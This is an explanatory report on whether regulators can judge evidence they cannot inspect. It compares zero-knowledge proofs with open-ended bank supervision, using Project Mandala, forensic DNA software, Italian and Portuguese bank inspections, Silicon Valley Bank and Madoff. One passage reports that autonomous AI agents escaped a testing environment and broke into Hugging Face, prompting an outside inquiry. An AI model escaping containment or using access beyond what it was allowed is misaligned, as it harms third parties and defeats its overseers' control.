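# Can regulators exercise meaningful judgment over evidence they are not allowed to inspect?

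## What regulators judge, and why some evidence is kept from them

Regulators oversee firms by judging evidence. Bank examiners read loan files, drug agencies study the results of clinical trials, and governments that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) may want to test a company's model or read its internal records. The firm usually holds this evidence and often has reasons, some of them good, not to hand it over. It can instead offer a substitute, such as a mathematical proof that the evidence meets a condition, or a summary by its own staff. People who design and study these arrangements disagree about whether a regulator who accepts such a substitute can still notice a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

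Project Mandala, a banking experiment, is a detailed example of such an offer. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, ran it with the central banks of Australia, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore. Supervisors often check cross-border payments by hand, after they have been made. Under Mandala, a bank that plans a large payment abroad first receives a checklist of the rules that apply to it. These may, for example, bar payments to anyone on a sanctions list or require approval for foreign loans above a set limit. Once the payment passes, software generates a cryptographic proof of compliance, which travels with the payment instruction. According to BIS's *Streamlining cross-border transaction compliance* (2024), no unencrypted data leave the bank, and central banks can monitor compliance in real time. When it announced the results, BIS (2024) said that whoever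 receives the proof can verify it without seeing the underlying customer data.

The Mandala project team chose rules based on quantifiable measures because programmers can easily turn them into code. Suppose a borrower sets up forty shell companies, none of them on a sanctions list, and has each take out a loan just under the limit. Every payment might pass and every proof might verify, but an examiner who could read the files could notice that all forty companies share an address. BIS treats the search for such patterns as separate work. Two of its other projects, Aurora and Hertha, support the detection of money laundering after it has happened. BIS also says that Mandala is purely experimental and that no central bank has committed to using it.

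### Conditions, inspection and the problem nobody listed

A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the evidence, fixed in advance, such as "No party to this payment is on the sanctions list." Predicate-checking is oversight that establishes only whether stated predicates hold. In open-ended inspection, the regulator examines the evidence itself and can choose each question based on what it has already seen. The two differ most when there is an unanticipated problem, meaning a fault for which the regulator had no predicate when oversight began.

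Hidden evidence is the records, data or model that the firm holds and the regulator may not see. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement about hidden evidence is true without revealing anything else about that evidence. A commitment is a short cryptographic value that binds the firm to hidden evidence, so that the firm cannot substitute something else when it later reveals the evidence. A summary presents evidence that the firm or another party has selected or aggregated. For example, the average result of a clinical trial is a summary of patient-level data, which are the separate records of each participant.

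*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes how access to a forensic program's source code revealed an unanticipated problem. In 2008 New York City's medical examiner began developing the Forensic Statistical Tool, software for analysing mixtures of DNA from crime scenes. After repeated presentations to a subcommittee of the state's forensic science commission, the office won approval and began using the program in criminal cases in 2011. Courts relied on that approval. When defence lawyers asked for the source code, the office refused, saying it was proprietary. In 2016 a federal judge ordered disclosure under a protective order. A defence expert then read the code and found a function that discarded data in certain circumstances without telling the user. Publications on the method had not clearly described the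 function, and the expert argued that someone must have added it after the validation studies and the approval.

Bamberger and colleagues reduce the issue to the well-defined question of whether the result in court came from the program that the regulator had certified. If the office had needed to prove this each time, a later change to the program could have been discovered years earlier without releasing any code. But somebody would have had to ask for the proof, and the office's failure to produce one would not have revealed what the new function did. If the function had been in the program from the start, the proof would have succeeded.

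### A working test of judgment

In this report, meaningful judgment means that a regulator can notice something nobody asked about, follow it up, weigh what it finds against the firm's own account, and act on the result, for instance by refusing approval. This test is the report's own, and no statute or court lays it down. Later sections apply it to each method of oversight.

These abilities do not always occur together. Mandala is strong on refusal because it holds back the funds until the checks are complete, but it gives regulators almost nothing to notice. In New York, the expert could notice and follow up but could not act. The subcommittee could refuse approval, but it could not learn about a later function from past presentations.

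A regulator's ability to weigh the firm's account is the easiest to overlook. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit in which a financial institution proves that its credit-risk scores came from the approved model. The auditor receives the proof, a key for checking it, and two cryptographic values that identify the model and the approved inputs. The result is either compliant or non-compliant. Scaramuzza and colleagues rightly expect the auditor to combine this result with other checks before issuing a certificate. If the institution says that its model scores one town lower than the next because of past defaults, the auditor cannot use the proof to test that explanation.

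### Why firms and governments withhold evidence

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes trade secrecy as one of the main grounds on which AI companies resist giving auditors access to their models. A confidentiality agreement only partly addresses this concern because, as Bamberger and colleagues observe, people cannot unsee information, even if they keep to the agreement. They cite a legal complaint by TargetSmart, an American campaign-data firm that had shown its code and client information to a prospective investor. According to the complaint, the investor represented TargetSmart's chief competitor and leaked the material to it. A regulator's staff and outside experts may also work for a competitor one day.

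Personal data raise a different problem, because a firm cannot waive the interests of the customers and patients in its records. An American insurer may set health premiums using only five factors, including age, location and tobacco use. Policharla (2024), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, points out that a pricing model can still discriminate, since facts such as age, location and household income are often good proxies for race and gender. To rule that out, an auditor has to examine how the insurer trained the model, but privacy law may protect the training data.

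For AI models, the security of the weights is also a concern. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. White-box access, in which an auditor sees the weights and internal activity, is therefore riskier than black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs. Black-box access still carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues list research in which outsiders with ordinary query access extracted training data, trained imitations of a model on its answers, or got around its safeguards.

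Governments also withhold evidence, often on grounds of national security. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* addresses the extreme case where the rules an agency must follow are classified, and proposes using zero-knowledge proofs to hold the agency to them. Bitan, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights*, propose a similar approach for police software, in which developers would prove claims about the software to a court without revealing it. Some of this secrecy has a sound purpose, because publishing a method for detecting insider trading would help insider traders. But Bamberger and colleagues warn that agencies and developers may claim more secrecy than they need, by mistake or to escape scrutiny. Courts generally defer to security claims, so few cases are known in which disclosure exposed a flaw, and that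 small number is poor evidence that flaws are rare.

Finally, the law limits what a government may search or compel. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches, although the third-party doctrine lets law enforcement obtain a person's bank data without a warrant. Blockworks' *A regulator’s radical defense of privacy* reports that Hester Peirce, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has attacked that doctrine. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves, and *Decrypting legal dilemmas* (Scheffler, 2021) analyses whether a court may still force someone to decrypt a device. This protection covers only individuals, so a company that wants to withhold its files needs other grounds, such as the limits of the regulator's statutory powers.

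### Not seen, not published, not requested

These reasons lead to different kinds of restrictions. A recipient of a Mandala proof may not see the customer data at all, while the expert in New York saw the code under a protective order that restricted only what could happen to it afterwards.

An inquiry at OpenAI in 2026 involved both kinds of limit. Autonomous agents built by the company had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions that the parties had agreed on beforehand. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers could not query the main model involved, so that part of the evidence stayed hidden from them. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report. Such a limit on publication doesn't affect the investigators' own judgment,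 but it stops everyone else from checking it. Embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators receive employee-like access to an AI developer's systems, staff and documents, raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

Sometimes a regulator could demand evidence and chooses not to. The SEC built the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that follows trading across American markets, and has since scaled back some of its most sensitive contents. SEC chair Paul Atkins defended the decision in December 2025, in remarks published by CLS Blue Sky Blog as *SEC Chair Speaks on Financial Surveillance and Privacy*. He said the government did not use all the information it received, and imagined a trading platform that could prove it had screened its users without keeping a permanent record of every person's payments. Peirce made a similar argument in the SEC's *Privacy in the House*. An agency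 that chooses not to demand evidence can change its mind when something looks wrong, provided the records still exist.

### "The one who decides must hear"

The question of how evidence must connect to a decision arose in American administrative law long before zero-knowledge proofs existed, in a dispute where nobody was hiding anything. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum charges for the agencies that sold livestock at the Kansas City Stock Yards. The statute required a "full hearing" first. The agencies brought fifty suits, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, had not considered their briefs, and knew the case only from conversations with department employees. An Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument but took no responsibility for the order.

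In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that, on the facts alleged, the agencies had not received a hearing: "The one who decides must hear." According to the order, the entire record had been carefully considered. The Court did not accept that statement as conclusive, because officials could then satisfy the statute merely by saying they had complied. It sent the case back so that the government had to answer the allegation. In 1938 the Court held the order void because there had been no full hearing.

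The 1936 opinion also allows assistants to make inquiries, an examiner to take testimony, and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it, so long as the officer who decides still considers and appraises the evidence that justifies the decision. The Court limited these rules to proceedings that resemble a trial and distinguished them from ordinary executive action, which includes much of everyday supervision. *Morgan* therefore does not oblige a bank examiner or an AI safety agency to open any particular file. Its reasoning is still relevant to them, and both sides of the present dispute can use it.

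A defender of proofs can argue that the law never required officers to read every page, since it lets them act on what subordinates distill from a vast record, and that a sound proof is a distillation the firm cannot fake. A critic can reply that a subordinate works for the regulator and can report something odd that no one had asked about, and that the officer can still consult the record. When the livestock case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court, the agencies argued that sifting had to cover the evidence as a whole and could not be one-sided. This was their argument, not the ruling, but any arrangement where the firm helps choose the predicate and keeps the file is vulnerable to the same objection.

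*Morgan* also suggests a solution that needs no cryptography. The Court said that if the official who heard the argument had also made the order, the only question would have been about delegation. An agency whose head may not see certain evidence could likewise delegate the decision to staff who are cleared to see it.

### Can proofs replace disclosure?

Those who think regulators can judge evidence they cannot inspect start from what Bamberger and colleagues call a verification dilemma, in which a party must disclose either far more than the point at issue requires or nothing. They argue that if a firm will never open its files, a proof should be compared with having no evidence. The argument is taken furthest in the abstract of a talk at Aarhus University on this line of work. According to the abstract, legal doctrine rests on the assumption that not all rights can be honoured and so balances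 harms, whereas cryptography permits legal processes that honour every right. Policharla writes that proofs can emulate white-box access to a model and its data while remaining black-box, with regulators specifying the questions they want answered.

This side also has practical arguments. Bank rules require "sufficient" reserves, and a regulator who wants a proof of sufficiency must first define it, which makes a policy choice explicit. Software can attach a proof to every payment, while human reviewers don't have time to check every one. Policharla adds that private auditors have typically taken their fees from the companies they audit.

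The opposing position is that judgment requires inspecting the evidence, and some of its best support comes from Bamberger and colleagues themselves. The parties to a proof must agree beforehand on what is to be proved. Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing less can make mistakes harder to find and may eliminate "serendipitous, unanticipated discoveries" from a wider reading. They suggest building in alerts and opportunities to revisit the original choices when something unexpected happens. This would help, but an automatic alert needs a trigger, and whoever writes it has to anticipate the problem in some form. Policharla's claim about white-box access is similarly limited to questions the regulator specifies, whereas an inspector with direct access to the model can also discover which questions to ask.

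Much of the disagreement depends on two factual questions. The first is how often serious faults are of a kind that no one had listed. If they seldom are, a well-chosen set of predicates misses little. The second is who controls the list of predicates once oversight has begun. A regulator who can test the same evidence against a new predicate whenever an answer looks strange keeps some ability to follow up, while one who needs the firm's agreement for each addition is largely limited to the original questions.

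## What bank examiners find by looking

American states began supervising banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government followed in 1863. Examiners can read a bank's loan files, question its staff and press for changes that no written rule requires. This makes bank supervision the fullest working example of open-ended inspection. Economists have measured some of its effects. Examiners have also missed large problems at firms where they had all the access they needed.

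### Why a bank can follow every rule and still be unsafe

Daniel Tarullo points out in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) that nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure the way an environmental agency can measure emissions from a factory's chimney. Regulators therefore set limits on things they can measure, mainly capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Banks must hold more capital against riskier assets, and the rules assign each type of asset a risk level in advance.

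Banks can satisfy such a rule while defeating its purpose. The first international capital rules required no capital against a credit line, which is a promise to lend on request, if the line ran for up to one year. Longer lines carried a weight of 50%. Banks responded by arranging many of their lines to run for just under a year. These lines met the rule, but customers are more likely to draw on them than on very short ones, so the banks were taking more risk than the regulators had presumably assumed. The public could not see this, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could, and they reported it. A proof that every line expired within a year would have been valid, but it would not have shown that many of them ran for almost the full year.

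Tarullo mentions a newer version that he knows only from hearsay. Regulators now require capital against every committed credit line, and some banks are said to offer "uncommitted" lines while privately assuring customers that they will honour them. Banks do not formally report uncommitted lines, so a regulator needs somebody inside the bank to spot the practice. Tarullo thinks the distinctive job of supervisors is to find conduct that obeys the rules but undermines the safety those rules were meant to provide.

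Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as a combination of two powers. Supervisors can gather non-public information without opening a formal investigation, by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing employees at all levels. They also have discretion over how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a product or starting enforcement. An unanticipated problem calls for both powers. An official would have needed access to the credit agreements to find the 364-day lines, and discretion to act on them because they breached no written rule.

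Wills wants governments to supervise the companies that build the most capable AI systems in the same way. He concedes that supervisors may act arbitrarily, defer to an industry that pays far better than their own agencies, leave firms unsure how to comply, and attract hackers seeking the information they hold. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore recommends supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, where the aim matters more than the dangers of official discretion, and where supervision could succeed. Banking offers some evidence on whether supervision can succeed.

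### An examination from start to finish

Supervisors begin with figures that banks report about themselves. Italian banks, for instance, send the Bank of Italy monthly information on their balance sheets and lending. Supervisors study these reports from their own offices and use them to help decide which banks to visit. Americans usually call the visit an examination and Europeans an on-site inspection.

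*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Bank of Italy inspects small mutual banks. Inspectors arrive unannounced in teams of five on average, with three from the central office in Rome and two from the local office. The team leader cannot come from the local office. Including inspectors from Rome makes the team less likely to be too friendly with the bank, while the local inspectors may already know something about the borrowers.

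Next the team chooses which loans to read. In the Portuguese central bank's special inspections of the country's eight largest banking groups in 2012 and 2013, inspectors selected most borrowers at random. In 2012 they also picked a few large borrowers by hand, and in 2013 they picked loans that looked especially likely to be overvalued. Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues explain in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* that the supervisors then extrapolated from the sample to each bank's whole portfolio. Random selection makes that possible, and it stops the bank from steering inspectors away from its worst files.

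Reading a bank's files can show that its reported figures are wrong. Suppose a hotel owes a bank €2 million and cannot pay the interest. The bank lends it another €100,000, which the hotel uses to make its payments on time. Bankers call this evergreening, and economists call a failing firm that survives on such loans a zombie firm. The bank has a motive to keep lending, because admitting that the hotel cannot pay would mean recording a loss and reducing the bank's capital. One Italian test for a non-performing loan is whether payments above a set amount are more than 90 days late. Software could run that test on the bank's records, but it would not flag the hotel's loan. Another category covers borrowers who are unlikely to repay in full unless the bank takes action, and somebody has to judge whether the hotel belongs in it. Inspectors can consult the hotel's original application, the papers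 approving the loan, the details of the collateral, and the emails between the bank and the hotel. The bank does not have to include any of these in its regular reports.

Inspectors also talk to people. In Portugal they could question loan officers, ask borrowers directly for information and visit them. Inspectors can then check what the bank tells them against borrowers' answers, which the bank does not control.

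The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, conducts its inspections more formally. Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis divide the process into four phases in *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk* (2026). First, the ECB notifies the bank, requests information and holds an opening meeting. Inspectors then review documents and interview staff at the bank. Next, they write a report and discuss it at a closing meeting. Finally, the ECB sends the chief executive a letter listing required or recommended actions and any deadlines. Some banks start fixing weaknesses right after the opening meeting, before inspectors have found anything.

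American examiners also rate the bank under a system called CAMELS. They score its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and add an overall score. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and means it must seek approval before changing its directors or senior managers. For a specific problem, examiners can send a notice called a Matter Requiring Attention. The notice carries no immediate penalty, but if the bank doesn't correct the problem, examiners can lower its rating or begin formal action, which may end in an order to stop, a fine or the removal of an official. The agencies generally keep ratings and notices confidential.

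### Measuring the effect of inspections

Supervisors tend to visit banks that already look troubled, so simply comparing inspected and uninspected banks is a poor way to measure what the visits achieved. Passalacqua and colleagues addressed this problem by using the Bank of Italy's inspection procedures between 2010 and 2017. Each year the central bank excluded the mutual banks that had passed its preliminary tests, and a computer ranked the remaining 143 or so, partly by factors such as location and organisation. Inspectors were scarce and reached only about 77 of these banks, so the other 66 served as a comparison group. The exact ranking rule is secret, and supervisors added about seven banks a year at their discretion, sometimes after a tip from a whistle-blower. But the inspected and uninspected banks looked alike beforehand, and several further tests gave similar results.

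After an inspection, a bank's stock of bad loans rose by about 3.6% and the money it set aside for losses by about 3.8%. Both changes came within a single quarter, too quickly for a decline in the borrowers' finances to be a likely explanation. The loans had already been bad, and the banks had not reported them as such. Total lending fell by about 2.3%, entirely because weak firms received less credit, and recovered after seven quarters. Inspected banks cut credit by about 66%, relative to uninspected banks, to the firms whose loans they had reclassified, and lent more to healthier firms and new customers. Board members became more likely to leave, and the banks hired more staff for their internal control departments.

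The Portuguese inspections were larger and more expensive. The 2012 inspection covered construction, real estate and closely linked industries, while the 2013 one covered nearly all corporate loans. Together they involved 58 central bank employees and 289 external auditors, who spent 153,000 hours on loans worth €92 billion. Bonfim and colleagues put the cost at around €10 million. The inspectors concluded that the eight groups needed to recognise additional losses of €861 million in 2012 and €1.1 billion in 2013. Combined, these losses were only about 2% of the loans assessed, but nearly two hundred times the cost of the inspections.

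Bonfim and colleagues tested whether the banks then behaved differently by comparing lending to the same firm by inspected and uninspected banks, lending by the same bank to zombie and healthy firms, and lending before and after the inspections. Inspected banks became about four percentage points less likely to refinance a zombie firm, a 20% reduction from the usual rate. An earlier version of the study, issued in 2020, put the reduction at four to nine points, so the lower figure is safer to use.

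After the 2012 inspection, banks reduced their lending to zombie firms only in the industries that inspectors had examined. If the banks had been reacting to fear of another inspection, they might have become more careful in other industries too. Bonfim and colleagues conclude that banks stopped refinancing these firms because the inspection had forced them to recognise the losses, so they no longer gained by hiding them. This suggests that a few inspections may not keep a whole firm honest.

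The 2013 inspection also relied on each bank's own external auditor, working under guidelines from the central bank and an independent auditor. It still uncovered more than a billion euros of unrecognised losses. Outsiders paid by a bank can evidently produce unwelcome findings, at least when a supervisor directs and monitors their work.

These studies are strong evidence that inspectors correct false answers, but weaker evidence that they find problems nobody anticipated. Supervisors in Italy and Portugal already knew to ask whether borrowers could repay. The banks had given the wrong answer, and the inspectors could tell because they had read the files. The studies mainly measure one part of meaningful judgment, the ability to weigh a firm's account against other evidence. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on how often inspectors notice something new.

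### Could supervisors do the same work from their desks?

Jo and colleagues compared inspections with desk reviews of banks' lending on commercial property, such as offices and shops. In 2021 and 2022 the ECB inspected 22 banks and reviewed 15 others from a distance. Another 44 banks received neither. The researchers measured each bank's coverage ratio, the money it has set aside for losses divided by its non-performing loans. After accounting for bank characteristics and economic conditions, they found that inspected banks' ratios were about 12 percentage points higher than they would otherwise have been. The effect reached nearly 20 points after six quarters and remained visible for most of the first nine. Desk reviews raised the ratio by up to 12 points within two quarters, but the effect then disappeared.

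Jo and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the inspections caused the difference, because the ECB chose banks according to risk. The study also cannot separate the effect of better information from the effect of ordering banks to make changes. The ECB imposed an average of 13.5 corrective measures on each inspected bank and rated 60% of them as high or very high in severity. Banks that had a desk review received an average of 5.1, and fewer than 30% of those were that severe. Inspectors may have demanded more because they saw more, but the ECB also treats inspections as the more forceful instrument.

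Software may make supervision from a distance more effective. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, by Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, studies a system that Brazil's central bank uses in supervising banks. Actions arising from the system led banks to reveal inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and to lend less to weak firms. Remote oversight succeeded here, but the supervisor had detailed data and could choose what to search for. A regulator who received only a proof would have neither the data nor that choice.

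Many countries inspect banks poorly. Alessandro Santoni (2026) reports in *The Limits of Supervising at a Distance* that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have repeatedly found in their reviews that on-site inspections are among the weakest parts of banking supervision. Santoni heads an inspection section at the ECB and argues that inspections remain essential, so he has an interest in the matter, but this finding reflects poorly on his own profession.

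### When the bank's own model supplies the answer

Large banks may use their own statistical models, once supervisors have approved them, to calculate some of their capital requirements. This gives banks a reason to prefer models that make their loans look safe. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested this effect in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* by comparing the models' predictions for individual loans in Germany with what the borrowers later did. The banks had systematically understated the risk, especially where they had more to gain from doing so. They also charged higher interest on loans that their models rated as safe, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier than the models predicted.

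A cryptographic proof that the approved model had produced each estimate would have succeeded throughout, despite the error in the estimates. Supervisors had also examined the models before approving them, and this did not prevent the error. Comparing the estimates with later defaults exposed it, and a regulator can make that comparison without reading any emails if it has the prediction and outcome for each loan.

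### Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California lender to technology companies, failed within three days of announcing a loss. Federal Reserve supervisors had been examining it for years. Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, uses the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, a report by its inspector general, and supervisory documents released after the failure to reconstruct what the supervisors knew.

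SVB had quadrupled in size in a few years, and 94% of its deposits were above the government insurance limit, compared with about 45% across the industry. Uninsured depositors have good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of their money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. It had given up its protection against rising rates, and it had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. At market prices, its equity at the end of 2022 was about minus $3 billion. Accounting rules let it report the bonds at their original value as long as it did not sell them, so its capital ratios stayed well above the legal minimum.

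SVB met its capital requirement, so a regulator who checked only that would have correctly concluded that it passed. Its failure is therefore evidence against relying on yes-or-no checks alone. But supervisors with full access did little better. They focused on the bank's procedures for managing liquidity (its ability to pay out cash on demand) and gave too little attention to how much cash it could actually raise. The inspector general found that they were reassured by the bank's growing holdings of government bonds, which are very unlikely to default. They apparently did not consider how much the bank would get for the bonds if it had to sell them quickly.

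Supervisors were also slow to act on the weaknesses they found. In July 2022 SVB fell short of the cash reserve its own stress test required. Its managers described the shortfall as "operational" rather than real, and supervisors may have accepted this, since they took no action. When the bank's models showed dangerous results for liquidity and interest rates, it changed the models' assumptions rather than its business. Tarullo writes that a clearer warning is hard to imagine. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of March 10.

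At SVB, the supervisors had access to the facts but failed to understand what they meant, challenge the managers' explanations, or use their powers in time. Even bank analysts outside the government knew about the bond losses from published accounts.

Tarullo also cautions against judging supervision by bank failures. When examiners persuade a bank to change course and it survives, the public never hears of it, and decisions that looked reasonable at the time look foolish after a collapse. Broader studies suggest on the whole that supervision makes banks safer. Yet three of America's 30 largest banks failed that spring, and Tarullo doubts that supervision is reliable enough for the regulatory system to depend on it as much as it does.

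### Access without checking

The Bernard Madoff case shows that access achieves little if inspectors do not test what they receive. Madoff ran an investment business in New York that reported steady profits for years and paid old clients with new clients' money. After receiving detailed complaints, the SEC examined the business three times and investigated it twice. Its staff questioned Madoff and collected his records. In 2009, after Madoff had confessed, the SEC's inspector general reported that the staff had never taken the basic step of confirming his trades with an independent third party.

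Madoff's records were forgeries, so reading more of them might not have helped. The decisive evidence was outside the firm, at the clearing house that would have held the shares. An examiner who trusts a firm's documents and a cryptographic proof computed from its data both depend on someone having checked those records against outside evidence. Proofs of reserves, which cryptocurrency exchanges use to show that they hold enough to repay their customers, have the same problem.

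An examiner can at least decide halfway through an examination to call the clearing house. The SEC had the authority to do so and enough complaints to justify it, but failed to use its powers. In the case of the New York forensic software, by contrast, secrecy kept the regulator from seeing a hidden function.

### How inspection turns into a checklist

Tarullo's most important argument is that supervision can become a matter of completing a checklist even when an agency's leaders want to be strict. The leaders see reports from many banks, identify a danger and make it a priority. These priorities accumulate into a list, and managers check that examiners have covered every item. An examiner who drops an item to pursue an odd feature of one bank risks a reprimand, particularly if the neglected item later causes trouble. Completing the list gives examiners a defence if something else goes wrong,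 but it uses up the time they need to investigate anything new.

Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether the prospect of blame for a future failure changes this calculation. They generally answer that a failure is unlikely and distant, while the consequences of ignoring their superiors' priorities are immediate. He admits that his survey is unscientific, but the mechanism is plausible. Open-ended inspection can become predicate-checking without any change in the law if examiners keep their access to the files but stop looking for anything that is not on the list.

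Limited staff and expertise make this worse. The combined assets of the five largest American bank holding companies grew from $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by only about half between 2001 and 2022. Examiners who once reviewed loan files may now have to assess complex derivatives. Tarullo thinks it very unlikely that the average supervisor at a large bank can detect hidden risks that the rules fail to contain.

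Political pressure also discourages supervisors from acting. In January 2006 the American banking agencies saw danger in commercial property lending and proposed guidance to restrain it. Members of Congress from both parties complained that the guidance would harm growth. Over the next few years more than 500 banks failed, many of them after heavy losses on such loans.

Bankers complain instead that supervisors use their discretion too freely and answer to nobody. Tarullo grants that examiners sometimes send formal notices about trivial matters to show their superiors that they are working, or insist on a standard procedure when the bank's own works as well. But he finds accountability weaker when examiners do too little. A bank that receives an unreasonable demand can complain to the agency's leaders, a member of Congress or a court. If examiners overlook a defective risk model, nobody outside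 the agency may find out until a crisis years later, and its senior officials may not know either.

Examiners can look inside a bank, but supervision is secret, so the public cannot see what they found, what they asked for or what they let pass. Tarullo warns that agency leaders can use this secrecy to carry out "stealth deregulation", by telling staff to relax their scrutiny while leaving the published rules unchanged. After SVB collapsed, the Federal Reserve released many of its supervisory documents, but the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervised the other two large banks that failed that spring, did not release its own.

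### What American regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have since narrowed what examiners look for. In June 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that supervisors should concentrate on material financial risks and pay less attention to processes and documentation. In October the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed a rule that would generally treat a practice as "unsafe or unsound" only if continuing it would likely cause material harm to the bank's finances. The Federal Reserve did not join the proposal but, according to Bowman, has aligned its policies with it. In October the Federal Reserve also announced plans to cut its supervisory staff by 30%.

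In November 2025 the Federal Reserve changed its ratings for large banks. A bank can now count as "well managed" even if examiners rate its governance and controls as deficient, as long as its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve began requiring specific approval for horizontal reviews, in which supervisors examine the same practice at several banks at once. These reviews can show that one bank is unusual, or that many have adopted the same trick, as they did with the 364-day credit lines.

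Both sides can cite SVB. Its supervisors spent too much time on procedures while its finances deteriorated, which supports Bowman's emphasis on material financial risks. Tarullo accepts that supervisors sometimes overreach on process but calls the exclusive focus on those risks "badly misguided". SVB also supports Tarullo's view, because its reported capital looked satisfactory while some of the clearest warning signs were in how it was managed, including the missing risk officer and the altered models. "Process" may also cover checks on the models that banks use to calculate their own risks, and outsiders cannot tell whether examiners have stopped making those checks.

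Tarullo expects political control to grow as well. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect the heads of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. He thinks the ruling will probably apply to the FDIC and the Comptroller, though perhaps not to the Federal Reserve. He also thinks officials who can be dismissed at will are more likely to favour short-term growth over safety.

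Tarullo places more hope in AI than in the other reforms he considers, though he calls its prospects speculative. An agency could give its own AI system the banks' reports, confidential supervisory records and outside assessments, and have it search for anomalies that nobody had specified in advance. Supervisors would investigate each warning and file a report on what they did about it. The filing requirement may matter as much as the software. A model that Federal Reserve staff in Washington already used had flagged a possible liquidity problem at SVB, and the published record contains no explanation of why nobody followed up.

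## What a zero-knowledge proof tells a regulator

Bank examiners often learn things they did not set out to learn, because a loan file contains more than the answer to any one question. Zero-knowledge proofs are designed to withhold that extra information. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced them in 1985 and defined exactly what it means to reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement. A regulator who checks such a proof therefore learns only that the statement is true.

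### How a proof can reveal nothing else

Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that their colours differ. Ben takes one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. She is right every time if the colours differ, but if they were the same she would have to guess, and her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million.

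Cryptographers call Ann the prover and Ben the verifier. The game has completeness, which means that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier, and soundness, which means that a prover with a false claim almost always fails. It also has zero knowledge, which means that Ben learns nothing except that the colours differ, so he never finds out which ball is red.

Ben ends up with a list of his coin tosses and Ann's answers, which always match. If he had already known that the colours differed, he could have written the same list without her. Cryptographers call a procedure that fakes such a record a simulator. A proof is zero-knowledge if, however the verifier behaves, some simulator can use only the fact that the claim is true to produce a record indistinguishable from the real one. Ben could therefore work out nothing more from the real list than from the fake one. The real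 list convinces him only because he tossed the coin before Ann answered, and it would not be evidence for anybody else.

A firm can avoid this back-and-forth by taking the coin tosses from a cryptographic function whose output it cannot control. The regulator then receives a single file that it can check at any time. Programmers must also turn the predicate into a long series of additions and multiplications, called an arithmetic circuit, C. As Scaramuzza and colleagues describe it, the firm then proves that it holds a hidden input w for which C(x, w) = y. For a bank, C might be a test for bad loans, w the loan book, x the permitted limit together with a commitment to the loan book, and y the result.

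### Holding an institution to its own rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) made an influential case for using zero-knowledge proofs in government. It argues that publishing the source code of an automated decision system is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold its operator to account. Instead, an agency could commit to its decision rule in advance and attach to each decision a proof that it had applied that rule. The paper calls the resulting property procedural regularity, meaning that everyone faces the same rule and no official can quietly change it for one person.

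One example from Kroll and colleagues is the lottery through which the United States awards some immigrant visas. In 2011 the State Department cancelled that year's results because an error in its program had drawn about 90% of the winners from people who applied in the first two days. The department could still have proved that it ran its declared program, since the error was in the program itself. Requiring a proof that every applicant had an equal chance would have exposed the error, because no such proof was possible, but somebody would have had to demand it. Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity does not make a rule fair, and they want lawmakers and programmers to decide in advance which other properties a system must have.

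Proofs of this kind also address a weakness in ordinary audits of AI. *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues, compares these audits with financial ones. Everyone sees the same balance sheet that a financial auditor certified, but customers of an AI company see only a model's answers, so they have little chance of noticing if the company has replaced the certified model with another. A proof of training can tie the model to its training data, and a proof of inference can tie each answer to the model.

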